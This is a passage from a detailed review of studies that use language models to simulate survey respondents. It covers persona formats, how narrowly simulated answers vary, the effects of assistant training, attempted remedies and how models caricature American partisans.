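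Much of the apparent benefit of a richer persona can come from replacing a badly chosen format. When Kang and colleagues rewrote the demographic facts for Qwen2.5 as first-person sentences, without adding a life story, the gaps fell from 2.63 and 4.50 to 0.27 and 0.73. The Wasserstein distance for Republicans was then 0.080, nearly the same as the 0.079 for the backstories.

A model can match the human gaps almost exactly and still match the distribution of human answers poorly. Mixtral with backstories came within 0.04 points of both human gaps, but its Wasserstein distances were at least twice those of Qwen2.5, whose gaps were less accurate.

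Models given simple personas understated the hostility between the parties, and models given backstories did so less. People's ratings of a party differ by about 1.6 points depending on their own party. The difference was 0.1 to 0.6 points with simple personas and 0.8 to 1.3 with backstories. Cohen's *d* was 2.2 for people, 0.1 to 0.6 for simple personas and 1.0 to 1.4 for backstories. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.14–0.27 with simple personas and 0.11–0.12 with backstories.

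Kang and colleagues report that backstories consistently gave the lowest distances. Among the personas tested on base models, backstories gave the lowest distance in all fifteen results for Democrats, but in only ten of the fifteen for Republicans. In further tests of Mistral Small on the meta-perception questions, longer stories and a larger pool of stories both reduced the distance. Filtering out inconsistent stories reduced it by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

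### Answering as a member or as an outsider

A model told to answer as a Republican could produce what Republicans say about themselves, or what Democrats imagine Republicans would say. The internet has plenty of both. Kang and colleagues call the first "deep binding" and the second "shallow binding". Many survey questions can't be used to distinguish the two, because outsiders guessing how a group would answer would give much the same answer as its members.

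The subversion questions can reveal shallow binding because members' own answers differ so much from outsiders' guesses. A persona with shallow binding would answer "Would you support this?" roughly as opponents expect people like it to answer, so the gap between self-report and outside guess would shrink. The gaps for simple personas are small, which is consistent with shallow binding.

Careless answering would also produce these results. A model that chose among the four options at random would have no gap, without imitating anybody. To separate the two explanations, one would check whether the personas' self-reports have moved towards the outsiders' guesses or just towards an even spread over the options. Kang and colleagues publish full answer distributions only for backstories on Qwen2 and for Generative Agent, so the simple personas can't be checked.

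Averaged across questions, the personas with backstories answered much as real party members did, but their answers to individual questions could differ. When asked about laws that would help their own party get elected, 23% of the Qwen2 personas said they would definitely support them, compared with 8% of people. The personas' average answer was about a third of the way from people's self-reports to opponents' guesses, which looks like an outsider's view. But 68% of the personas said they would never support freezing the social media accounts of the other party's journalists, compared with 40% of people. On that question, the personas' answers were further from opponents' guesses than real members' answers were.

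### How much the simulated partisans disagree

The published distributions also let readers directly compare the spread between perceivers. The table averages answers to the six subversion questions, scoring "never" as 1 and "definitely" as 4.

| | Average guess about opponents | SD of those guesses | Average self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.99 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| Qwen2 with backstories | 2.87 | 0.91 | 1.73 |
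| GPT-4o, Generative Agent | 2.54 | 0.48 | 1.10 |

The Qwen2 personas' guesses about the other party varied as much as people's guesses do. This is the closest match among the studies covered so far, and it compares predictions about groups on the same questions that people answered.

Generative Agent reproduced the size of the gap because two errors cancelled out. Its simulated partisans expected less subversion from opponents than people do, and they also admitted to less themselves. Almost none of them chose "definitely" on any of the twelve questions, while between 23% and 48% of people chose it when guessing about opponents.

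This is probably partly because GPT-4o was instructed to pick the option that best predicts what the character will say. If a certain kind of Democrat has a 60% chance of answering "probably" and a 40% chance of answering "definitely", the best prediction for every such Democrat is "probably", so none of them answers "definitely". GPT-4o's training as an assistant may also have narrowed its answers, as such training seems to have done for the Gemma model that Amin and colleagues tested. The life stories given to GPT-4o were just as long as those given to the base models, so detailed personas don't guarantee a realistic spread of answers.

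The Qwen2 personas could match the spread of people's answers without differing from one another in what they expect. A base model could give every persona the same wide set of probabilities, and random draws would then produce a realistic spread. The test statistics in the appendix are consistent with one score per respondent, averaged over six answers. If all personas had drawn every answer independently from the same distribution, these scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the gap by the effect size, *d*, gives a standard deviation of 0.23 for the Qwen2 personas and 0.22 for people, so some of the personas do seem consistently more suspicious than others. But if the questions came in a single conversation, a random first answer might have made the later ones more similar to it.

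For the five base models, the same division gives an average standard deviation of 0.30 with simple personas and 0.29 with backstories, both higher than the 0.22 for people. These figures pool guesses and self-reports, so they are only a rough guide to disagreement about opponents. Still, the base models' answers already varied enough without backstories, which mainly moved their centre.

### Whether the right person holds the right view

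Personas' answers could vary as much as people's and still not match the right individuals, with the most suspicious answers coming from personas whose human counterparts are trusting. Testing for this requires basing each persona on a real person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) did this with the Moore-Berg survey in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* A digital twin is a persona based on what one person has told researchers, and its answers are predictions of that person's answers.

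The Moore-Berg respondents rated how warmly they felt towards each party and how evolved and civilised they considered its members, then guessed how the other party would answer. Democrats overestimated Republicans' prejudice by 24.0 points out of 100 and their dehumanisation by 33.2. Republicans overestimated Democrats' prejudice by 25.4 points and their dehumanisation by 37.6. Wang and colleagues gave six models a profile of each respondent that listed party, strength of party identity, ideology, age, gender, race, education, income, location and employment.

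To judge whether the twins tracked individuals, they used a residualised correlation. Subtract the average answer of the respondent's party from each person's answer, and subtract the average of that party's twins from each twin's answer. Then correlate what is left:

residualised correlation = Corr(Y − mean of Y in the party, P − mean of P in the party)

where Y is a person's answer and P is the twin's. A value of 1 means that Democrats who feel more hated than other Democrats have twins that stand out in exactly the same way. A value of zero means that the twin's answer says nothing about where a person stands within the party. Without the subtraction, a twin could get credit just for knowing which party someone belongs to.

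If a set of twins matched every Democrat perfectly, shuffling the twins' answers among the Democrats would leave the average and standard deviation correct and the Wasserstein distance at zero, but the residualised correlation would drop to about zero. The twins' answers can therefore have the correct group gap and spread even if they contain no information about who holds which perception.

| Model | Average error in the four gaps, points | Residualised correlations | Average correlation |
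|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.0 | 0.16 to 0.23 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.8 | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15.8 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69.4 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | −0.02 to 0.06 | 0.02 |

The models also did badly on the averages. The four human gaps average 30 points, so predicting no misperception would be off by 30 points on average. Three of the six models were off by more.

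GPT-5.4's average correlation of 0.22, when squared, means that a straight-line prediction would explain about 5% of the variance among members of the same party. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share is practically zero. Each gap combines one party's guesses with the other party's ratings of its own feelings, so the correlations mix two kinds of answer.

A perfect score of 1 isn't a fair target, because people's answers contain some noise and a twin's answer may include a random draw. Demographic facts also have limited predictive value. In the token study by Dias and colleagues, the regression on personal facts amounts to a correlation of 0.30 to 0.36 with where people centred the parties. That study covered a different subject, but by its standard GPT-5.4 may have used a fair part of the predictive information in a short profile.

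In another part of the study, Wang and colleagues used twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions. The clearest case of the twins getting the average effect about right without tracking individuals was a classic framing experiment, in which people respond differently when a choice is described in terms of losses instead of gains. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among the twins, but the residualised correlation was 0.003, so the twins' answers didn't predict who would answer higher or lower than others who saw the same version. In an experiment on how people value proportions of lives saved, the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the twelve, but the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

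### What a richer persona adds

Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of detail in the prompt, using 1,387 Democrats and Republicans from the group with 500 answers each. The prompt gave only the person's party, nine facts, or a written summary of the fuller profile. GPT-5.4 missed the human gaps by 26.1 points with the party alone, 26.5 with nine facts and 23.7 with the summary. Qwen3.8 missed by 23.8, 20.5 and 29.2 points, so it did worst with the most detailed prompt. These people had never answered the Moore-Berg questions, so the models could only be compared with the original sample's averages. That comparison can't show whether more detail helps the models track individuals.

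Real answers reduced the error in the models' averages far more reliably than extra detail did. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's error on a small part of the original sample and subtracted it from the new predictions. With 115 human respondents, GPT-5.4's error fell from 26.5 to 7.2 points. But this correction shifts every prediction within a comparison by the same amount, so it adds no information about which Democrats feel most hated. Even with the best possible weighting, adding GPT-5.4's predictions to human answers would have reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by only about 6%.

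A rich persona can therefore bring a model's average guess closer to people's, and a base model can produce roughly the right amount of disagreement, but neither result shows that individual personas guess as the corresponding people would. The Qwen2 backstories have a realistic spread but no real individuals to check them against. The digital twins have real counterparts, but Wang and colleagues don't report how widely the twins' guesses vary. The backstories could be of some use to someone who only needs a plausible range of partisan suspicion, but finding out which Democrats most exaggerate Republican hostility would still require asking Democrats, because either set of personas would reveal very little about that.

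## Simulating one person at a time versus asking for the whole distribution

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) proposed using language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. According to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025), the researchers described each ANES participant to GPT-3 in the first person, then compared the model's answers with people's within groups such as women or Republicans. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) later used similar personas to ask ChatGPT 3.5 how warmly people feel towards various groups. The average answers were close to those in the ANES, but they varied less than people's. The narrow spread could come from the model itself or from asking for one respondent at a time. One way to find out is to ask the same model for a group's whole distribution.

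### Two ways to ask about the same group

Gong and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They took the human answers from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They sorted respondents into twenty groups by ideology (five levels from very liberal to very conservative), gender, and whether they were white. With 84 policy questions per group, there were 1,680 distributions to predict.

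To simulate individuals, the researchers asked the model for the opinion of someone "selected at random" from a group such as liberal white women. The model wrote a one-sentence reason and then chose an answer. Twenty runs of the same prompt made up one distribution. To get the whole distribution at once, the researchers described the same group and asked the model what percentage of it would choose each answer.

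The simulated individuals' answers are self-reports, so they should vary as much as the real group's answers do. The stated percentages instead measure the model's estimate of the group's diversity.

Gong and colleagues scored both methods by differences in means and standard deviations, and by Wasserstein distance. They rescaled the means to run from 0 to 1 and normalised the distance so that questions with different numbers of options could be compared.

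Asking directly for the distribution gave the more accurate average in 73% of the 1,680 cases and the smaller Wasserstein distance in 77%. Its advantage averaged about 0.10 on both measures. The difference in spread was more striking, with the simulated individuals' SD averaging 0.42 too low and the stated distributions' SD averaging 0.04 too high. These SD errors must be in points on the answer scale, because the largest single error was 0.59 and an SD on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 0.5.

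Most of the simulated individuals' error came from groups in which all twenty simulated individuals gave the same answer. The prompt asked for a random member of the group, so a model that followed it literally would have given answers about as varied as those of twenty real members. When a group really was close to unanimous, identical answers were nearly right, and the simulated individuals were sometimes more accurate than the percentages the model stated.

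### Results by ideology

For the direct request, Gong and colleagues report how much the errors for each ideological group differ from those for moderates. The questions were the same for every group, so combining these differences with the overall averages gives approximate results for each group.

| Ideology | Wasserstein distance | Error in the average | SD too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
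| Liberal | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Conservative | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Very conservative | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The errors in the average are probably also in scale points, because a Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the difference in means on the same scale.

The model slightly overstated how divided each ideological group is, most of all for liberals. It estimated the spread of views most accurately for very conservative people, but its estimates of their average views were the least accurate, with an error about 50% larger than for moderates.

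The differences in spread between ideological groups are small compared with the errors on individual questions. The predicted SD ranged from 0.42 too low to 0.59 too high, and these errors had a standard deviation of 0.12. The predicted SD was too high by 0.04 on average, but the error on any given question could be much larger.

Some of the excess may also come from questions with only two options. On these questions, a wrong average is enough to make a group look more divided, as with the percentage guesses in the More in Common survey. Gong and colleagues say the SD is mainly of interest for questions with more options, though the number of options had no detectable effect on the size of the error.

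The survey's results came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o mini's training data runs to October of that year. If the model saw some of the results, they probably helped the direct request more, because published survey tables give percentages rather than individual answers.

People, by contrast, underestimate spread. When Dias and colleagues asked Americans to show the distribution of each party's opinions with tokens, the typical answer had less than half the true SD. The two studies used different issues and scales, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that GPT-4o mini's stated distributions are closer to the real groups than to one person's estimate of them. They don't measure how much perceivers disagree with each other, because the prompt didn't specify who was guessing.

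### How common narrow answers are

Li and colleagues measured narrowness from the probabilities that GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 assigned to each answer, not from repeated runs, so neither temperature nor random sampling affected the results. Their 395 personas combined sex, race, education and religion. The questions, from the 2020 ANES, were about abortion law and unauthorised immigrants.

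On abortion, a single answer accounted for more than 95% of responses in 40% of the real groups, compared with 80% of the simulated groups for both GPT-4 and the largest Llama. On immigration, this was true of 30% of the real groups and nearly all of the simulated ones, except those from the smallest Llama.

The human percentages are too high, so the real contrast is greater. The survey had about 6,500 respondents, an average of sixteen per group, and a group with one respondent is unanimous by definition. Weighted by population, the most common answer in a group had an average share of only 56% on abortion and 59% on immigration. The middle-sized Llama matched the human figure of 40% on abortion, but probably more because the groups were small than because the model was realistic.

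Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, looked for the same problem in four datasets that pair people's answers with a model's predictions of them. Besides the standard deviation, they calculated the effective number of answer options in use, which is 2 if answers split evenly between two options and 1.4 if they split 90 to 10.

| Dataset | Model | Median ratio of model SD to human SD | Questions on which the model used fewer options |
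|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy (18 behavioural studies) | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 99% |
| Twin-2K-500 (a long survey of 2,058 people) | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.58 | 94% |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B | 0.49 | 95% |
| ANES 2016 | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 75% |

The ANES row uses the predictions that Argyle and colleagues released, which cover only four questions. The 75% is therefore three of the four questions, and the SD was too low on two of the four. This is weak evidence that GPT-3 had the right spread, but the other three rows cover hundreds of questions and their results agree with each other.

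The Megastudy and SocSci210 predictions were made at a temperature of zero, so each persona could give only its most likely answer. This explains some of the narrowness in those rows, but probably not most of it, because Suchecki and Florès found little variation even when they ran each persona repeatedly.

Researchers often don't check for the problem. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using models in place of people, and 35 of them tested only averages or other group-level results.

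Newer models also give narrow answers. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) tested nine open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. In their data, 1,991 Chileans had each chosen between two policy proposals twenty times, and the researchers had the models make the same choices under personas. They then repeated the test with three of the models on 843 French and 434 Brazilian participants.

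To measure spread, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia placed real and simulated people on two-dimensional maps based on their choices. The variance of the simulated people's positions was 0.4% to 10.5% of the human variance, which means their standard deviation was about 6% to 32% of the human one. The simulated variance was also lower than the human variance in all 270 comparisons they made after refitting the maps from different starting points.

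The simulated people may be close together on the map partly because the models' choices were erratic, so a crowded map doesn't necessarily mean that they all chose the same policies. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the models' choices. A choice that depends on the order carries little information about the persona, so it does less to separate that persona from the others.

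### Why simulated people give the likeliest answer

Three explanations are common, and they can all be true at once. Li and colleagues favour one based on guessing. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy and a model has to guess the view of an unknown member. If it always guesses support, it is right 60% of the time. If it guesses support only 60% of the time, to match the group, it is right less often:

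0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The same holds for any number of options. If *p* is the share of the group that holds each view and *q* is how often the model guesses that view, the expected rate of correct guesses is the sum of *p* × *q* over all the options. This can't exceed the share of the most common view, and the model reaches that limit by always guessing that view.

Personas whose groups share a majority view then give identical answers. The paper's title refers to this with *Das Man*, the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people repeat.

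Li and colleagues trace the habit to next-word training, but that training rewards something else. It scores a model by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If 60% of the relevant texts continue with "support" and the model gives that word a probability of *q*, then

expected score = 0.6 ln *q* + 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

This is highest at *q* = 0.6, where it equals −0.67. At *q* = 0.99, it falls to −1.85, because the model gets a large penalty each time the text contains "oppose". A model trained only this way should therefore roughly reproduce the split in its training texts.

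The majority guess must have another cause. Setting the temperature to zero produces it, and so does telling the model to predict a character's most likely answer, as in the Generative Agent method from the previous section. Neither can explain the lopsided probabilities that Li and colleagues found, because they read the probabilities directly and didn't ask for a best prediction.

### What training as an assistant does

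All four models that Li and colleagues tested had been through a second stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) describe this stage in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. The model then writes several responses to the same request, an evaluator picks the better ones, and further training makes similar responses more likely.

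This process need not preserve the proportions in the original text. If evaluators usually prefer a moderate answer to a hostile one, the moderate answer becomes more likely, however many people hold the hostile view. Lyman and colleagues cite computer science research showing that the second stage makes a model's probabilities match its training text less closely and its responses to a repeated prompt less varied.

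Their own experiments, published in *Sociological Methods & Research*, measured the content of models' answers, not how much the answers vary. They compared open models before and after assistant training. In one group prediction task, models answering as personas based on 1,322 survey respondents had to give four words that describe Democrats and four that describe Republicans.

People used negative and extreme words more often for Republicans than for Democrats, and so did the models before assistant training. After training, the gap was much smaller, and the models were less negative than people about both parties. In a simpler test, a third of the prompts described someone who dislikes a particular group. About a third of the responses were negative before assistant training, compared with 9% afterwards. Losing most of the negative responses could by itself narrow the spread, although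 Lyman and colleagues didn't calculate this.

Assistant training also made it easier to tell from the four words which party a persona belonged to, and this brought all but one of the models closer to the human result. So assistant training may remove some of the variety found in people's descriptions of the parties while making the models' descriptions depend more realistically on who is speaking.

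The spread figures from other studies fit this explanation. GPT-3, which had little training as an assistant, had a nearly human spread on the four ANES questions. The Qwen2 base model that Kang and colleagues used also came close to the human spread. Gemma 3 12B's estimates varied far less after assistant training, and this is the strongest evidence of the three because it is the only comparison of the same model before and after.

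### What personas leave out

A persona can narrow the range of answers even if the model has no flaws. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia gave their models only a person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale. At a temperature of zero, a model must give the same answer to the same pair of proposals for any two Chileans who share those three traits, though two such people may well disagree in real life. The less the listed traits explain people's answers, the less variation we can expect them to produce.

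Longer personas should relax this limit, but they haven't removed the problem. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 received each participant's data from earlier surveys on demographics, personality, cognitive tests and economic preferences. Its answers still varied only 63% as much as the human answers.

Ahn and colleagues tested how much of the information in these records the models use. They measured how well the models predicted each person's deviation from the average answer to a question. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's predictions accounted for 0.1% of the variance with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic facts, and 4.4% with the full record. Ridge regression, an ordinary statistical method, reached 9.0% with the same records. In the Twin-2K-500 data, the regression reached 15.4%, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4.1 mini.

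The regression had an advantage because, unlike the models, it was trained on other participants' answers to the same question. Even so, its results show that the records contain a good deal of information that the models didn't use.

Random noise in people's answers explains less than half of what the models missed. The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable. The model explained 5.3% of the variance, about an eleventh of the stable share.

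A long record also helps little if it is unrelated to the question. On ten questions about participants' own support for policies, GPT-4.1 mini captured 13.4% of the variance by predicting people's reactions to the particular policy. On 29 questions outside that task, the figure was 0.4%. Political attitudes may be among the easier subjects for a persona.

In the Megastudy, the correlation between GPT-4.1's answers and people's deviations from the average was only about 0.2. With so little information about individuals, the best predictions would stay close to the average and vary about a fifth as much as people's answers. GPT-4.1's answers varied three times that much, and most of the variation was unrelated to the differences between the real people. The answers therefore varied too much to predict individuals well, though still too little to represent a population. In all four datasets,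 guessing the average answer for everyone was slightly more accurate than using the model.

### Which remedies help

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) classifies better prompts and fine-tuning as heuristic repairs, which are meant to make simulated answers interchangeable with people's. The table shows how several such repairs affected the spread of simulated answers and what else changed.

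| Remedy | Spread before and after | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for percentages (Gong and colleagues) | SD 0.42 too low; then 0.04 too high | More accurate averages |
| Fine-tune GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers (Ahn and colleagues) | 63% of human SD; then 93% | Average error rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100 |
| Combine answers from narrower groups (Li and colleagues) | Wider on abortion, little change on immigration | Less accurate on abortion |
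| Label the ends of the left–right scale, Chile (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia) | 6.2% of human variance; then 1.6% | Agreement with people's choices rose by 5 percentage points |

In the Megastudy, fine-tuning made the model's answers vary almost as much as people's. But the correlation between its average answers and people's fell from 0.77 to 0.59, and it became worse at telling people apart. Fine-tuning doesn't always make answers more varied. The SocSci210 model, from *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, gave the least varied answers of the four models that Ahn and colleagues examined. However, its developers ran it at a temperature of 0.6, where its answers would probably have varied more than they did at zero.

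The third remedy in the table relies on GPT-4 giving different answers when a persona includes more detail. When GPT-4 received a persona's sex, race and education, it usually answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the persona also had a religion, it usually answered that abortion should be allowed only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Li and colleagues suggest asking about many narrow groups and weighting the answers by group size, which gives a more varied result than asking about "men" directly.

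In a real survey, the answers of narrower groups add up to those of the larger group. GPT-4's didn't, so part of the variety gained by asking about narrower groups is an artefact. On abortion, asking this way lowered the chance that GPT-4's answer for women matched that of a randomly chosen woman from about 50% to about 35%. It added little variety on immigration, because GPT-4 gave the same answer for nearly all the narrower groups.

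In Chile, Qwen3 32B had divided left from right on the proposals in roughly the reverse of the human pattern. Telling the model that 1 means extreme left and 10 means extreme right corrected the direction. In France and Brazil, these labels also raised the model's variance to 28% and 19% of the human variance, but this gain disappeared when Fuentes-Jofre and Candia reversed the order of the proposals. A model can evidently get better at predicting who disagrees with whom without simulating a realistic range of people.

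Raising the temperature has also been disappointing. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* used a temperature of 1.2 to make answers more diverse. Twelve open models received the profiles of 341 people and rated how much they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel. The ratings from ten of the models still differed significantly from people's. The closest model's ratings were 0.28 points from people's on the five-point scale, more than four times the distance between two halves of the human sample. Many of the models were wrong about the centre of the distribution, which a higher temperature isn't designed to fix.

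Base models avoid the effects of assistant training, but they are awkward to use. Lyman and colleagues tried six of them on the four-word task. Five kept writing after the fourth word, sometimes adding new facts about the persona, and the sixth almost always stopped after one word. Researchers can cut off the extra text, and Kang and colleagues showed that careful filtering can make base models useful, but this takes more work than asking a chatbot a question.

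Asking for percentages is the only remedy in the table that greatly improved the spread and also made the averages more accurate. The wording of the request mattered little. Asking for a one-sentence reason lowered the SD by about 0.01, which slightly reduced the excess spread. Reminding the model that distributions needn't be symmetrical had no detectable effect on the spread.

The errors of stated distributions are also fairly predictable. Gong and colleagues predicted them using only the question's wording, the group and the prompt. On held-out questions, their predictions explained 69% of the variation in the spread error and 53% of the variation in the Wasserstein distance. For simulated individuals, the same approach did worse than assuming the average error every time. A pollster could therefore estimate in advance which stated distributions to distrust and interview people on those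 questions instead. Stated distributions can't replace simulated individuals when researchers need, for example, to ask follow-up questions or see how someone responds to a political message.

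## Caricature in simulated partisans

Simulated respondents usually vary less than real ones, and models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. GPT-4, for example, placed the American parties almost three times as far apart as their supporters really are. Both errors contribute to caricature, but either can occur without the other. A model can put Democrats and Republicans too far apart while giving each party a realistic range of opinion, or it can get both party averages right but make each party's members nearly identical. Many measures of caricature respond to both errors, so a bad score often doesn't show which one caused it.

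### Two tests for text

Both errors are easy to measure on a numerical scale but harder to measure in free text, such as an online comment. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) define a caricature as text that exaggerates a group's distinguishing traits beyond what a meaningful reply to the topic would call for. A simulated conservative who answers a question about healthy eating with a paragraph on limited government would fit the definition. *CoMPosT* tests for caricature in two steps.

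The first step is to check whether a program can tell the group's text from anyone else's. GPT-4 writes 100 comments on a topic as a conservative and 100 on the same topic as "a person". Another program turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. A classifier trains on 80% of the comments, labeled by type, and then sorts the rest. The score is its accuracy on the rest, and 50% is no better than chance.

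A high score isn't necessarily an error, since conservatives do hold distinctive views on many topics. The score also doesn't distinguish between the two errors, because two sets of comments are easy to separate if they are far apart or if each set varies little. For example, Cheng and colleagues' simulated interviews varied less than their simulated forum comments and were easier to classify.

The second step measures exaggeration. GPT-4 also writes as a conservative with no topic at all. Cheng and colleagues find the words that distinguish this text from the plain person's comments on the topic, and average the embeddings of the sentences that contain them. This gives one point for the persona and one for the topic, and the line between them is an axis. Each comment gets a number for how closely it points towards the persona end. The last step is to rescale:

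exaggeration = (conservative on topic − person on topic) / (conservative with no topic − person on topic)

If the three averages are 0.1 for the conservative on the topic, −0.2 for the plain person and 0.3 for the conservative with no topic, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A score of 0 means the simulated conservative writes about the topic as the plain person does, and a score of 1 means the comment is as much about being conservative as one written with no topic.

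Cheng and colleagues applied the tests to fifteen personas in two settings: forum comments on thirty pairs of general and specific topics, and open-ended answers to thirty contentious survey questions. The classifier could pick out every persona. "Conservative" was among the five most exaggerated personas in both settings, along with nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle-Eastern. Exaggeration was highest on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and education, and fell as topics became more specific. The difference in exaggeration between uncontroversial and controversial topics was largest for the conservative and liberal personas, perhaps because an ordinary comment on abortion is already political.

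These findings are about GPT-4 in 2023 and involve no text by real conservatives. The model's own output defines both ends of the exaggeration scale. If real conservatives bring politics into conversations about health, the test would count an accurate imitation as a caricature. The test can also miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women had low scores, although when given no topic they wrote things like an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner.

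### Imitating real users of X

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) compared simulated text with what people wrote. They had six models reply to the same posts that 1,186 X users had replied to, all of whom had posted about the 2024 US presidential election. The models were a small and a large one from each of Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. One version of the prompt contained only a score for the user's political leaning, while the other contained the username, the bio and thirty earlier posts, but no score. A classifier then labelled every reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

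When the prompt included the user's own posts, simulated partisans took their own side much more consistently. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were pro-Republican about 45% of the time with only the leaning score and 95% of the time with the posts. For neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

The 95% is probably too high. A user counted as Republican if the average score of fifty posts was above 0.25, with pro-Republican posts scored +1, neutral posts 0 and pro-Democratic posts −1. Someone with thirteen pro-Republican posts and thirty-seven neutral ones would qualify. A simulation of that person that is partisan in nearly every reply would match her party but exaggerate how often she takes its side. Nudo and colleagues found this most clearly in the large Mistral and DeepSeek models, whose replies were more uniformly partisan than the users' own. The large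 Gemini model came closest to the users when it had their posts.

The models exaggerated style too. About 13% of people's posts contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, compared with 49% or more of Mistral's. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly twenty times as often as people did, and some campaign hashtags ten to fifteen times as often. A standard classifier rated about 5% of people's replies as toxic. The models produced very little toxic text when given only a leaning score, but Google's models exceeded the human rate when the prompt included the users' posts. Most models' replies also tended to be more toxic than the median of the thirty posts they were shown, so the models weren't just copying the user's usual tone.

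In small batches, the models' partisan replies used a wider vocabulary than people's, but as Nudo and colleagues pooled more replies, the models' vocabulary became more repetitive than people's. Reading only a handful of simulated posts would therefore make the whole set seem more varied than it is.

Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, though the difference in hashtags was slight. They blame training that favours slogans and other striking words, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that all thirty posts came from a collection about the election, which made the users seem to talk only about politics. Nudo and colleagues accept that a user's general posts might have given different results. This explanation would also fit Kang and colleagues' finding that life stories mostly brought simulated partisans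 closer to real ones. The life stories were much longer than a leaning score but were mostly about things other than party, so the kind of detail in a persona may matter more than the amount.

### How much party explains

Exaggeration is easier to measure when the answers are numbers. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had models answer thirty policy questions as respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. The abstract gives the number of models as 18, though the tables list about thirty. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the best, predicted 72% of individual answers correctly. The draft's two accuracy measures imply that always guessing the majority's answer would have been right about 57% of the time.

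Shor and colleagues used regressions to predict people's answers from their characteristics, then did the same with the models' answers to see which characteristics the models relied on. The models relied heavily on party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used any other characteristic accurately.

For every model listed, the typical error in a party's level of support for a policy was also larger for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-4.1 nano, for instance, was off by 8 percentage points for Democrats and 24 for Republicans, and Grok 4.1 Fast was off by 12 and 30.

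A poll of the whole simulated population would hide much of this. GPT-3.5's errors averaged 18 points for Democrats, 17 for Independents and 30 for Republicans. If the groups' errors had all been in the same direction on each issue, the error for the full sample would have averaged about 21 points. It averaged 10, so about half cancelled out. The errors would partly cancel if the model made Democrats too liberal and Republicans too conservative, but also if it did the reverse.

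Shor and colleagues also say that accuracy is lower for rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 don't support that example. The model's median error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for White Republicans, so it was inaccurate for Republicans in general.

Questions with two answers can't separate an error in a group's average from an error in its spread, and neither can the percentages in the More in Common survey. For example, a model that gives 90% support among Republicans and 10% among Democrats, when the real figures are 70% and 30%, doubles the gap between the parties and also makes each party look more unanimous than it is.

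Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, mostly used longer scales and measured the errors separately. In one of their three surveys, 622 online workers used a seven-point scale to answer fourteen questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The personas listed age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. In the table, 1 means the same as among people.

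| Model's figure ÷ human figure | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| SD within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

Qwen's main error was to put the parties too far apart. Its simulated members of each party varied almost as much as real ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is much newer and more capable than the models in most of these studies, put the parties too far apart and also made the members of each party too similar. However, it answered all the questions for a persona in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent with each other, so the comparison with the other two models isn't quite fair.

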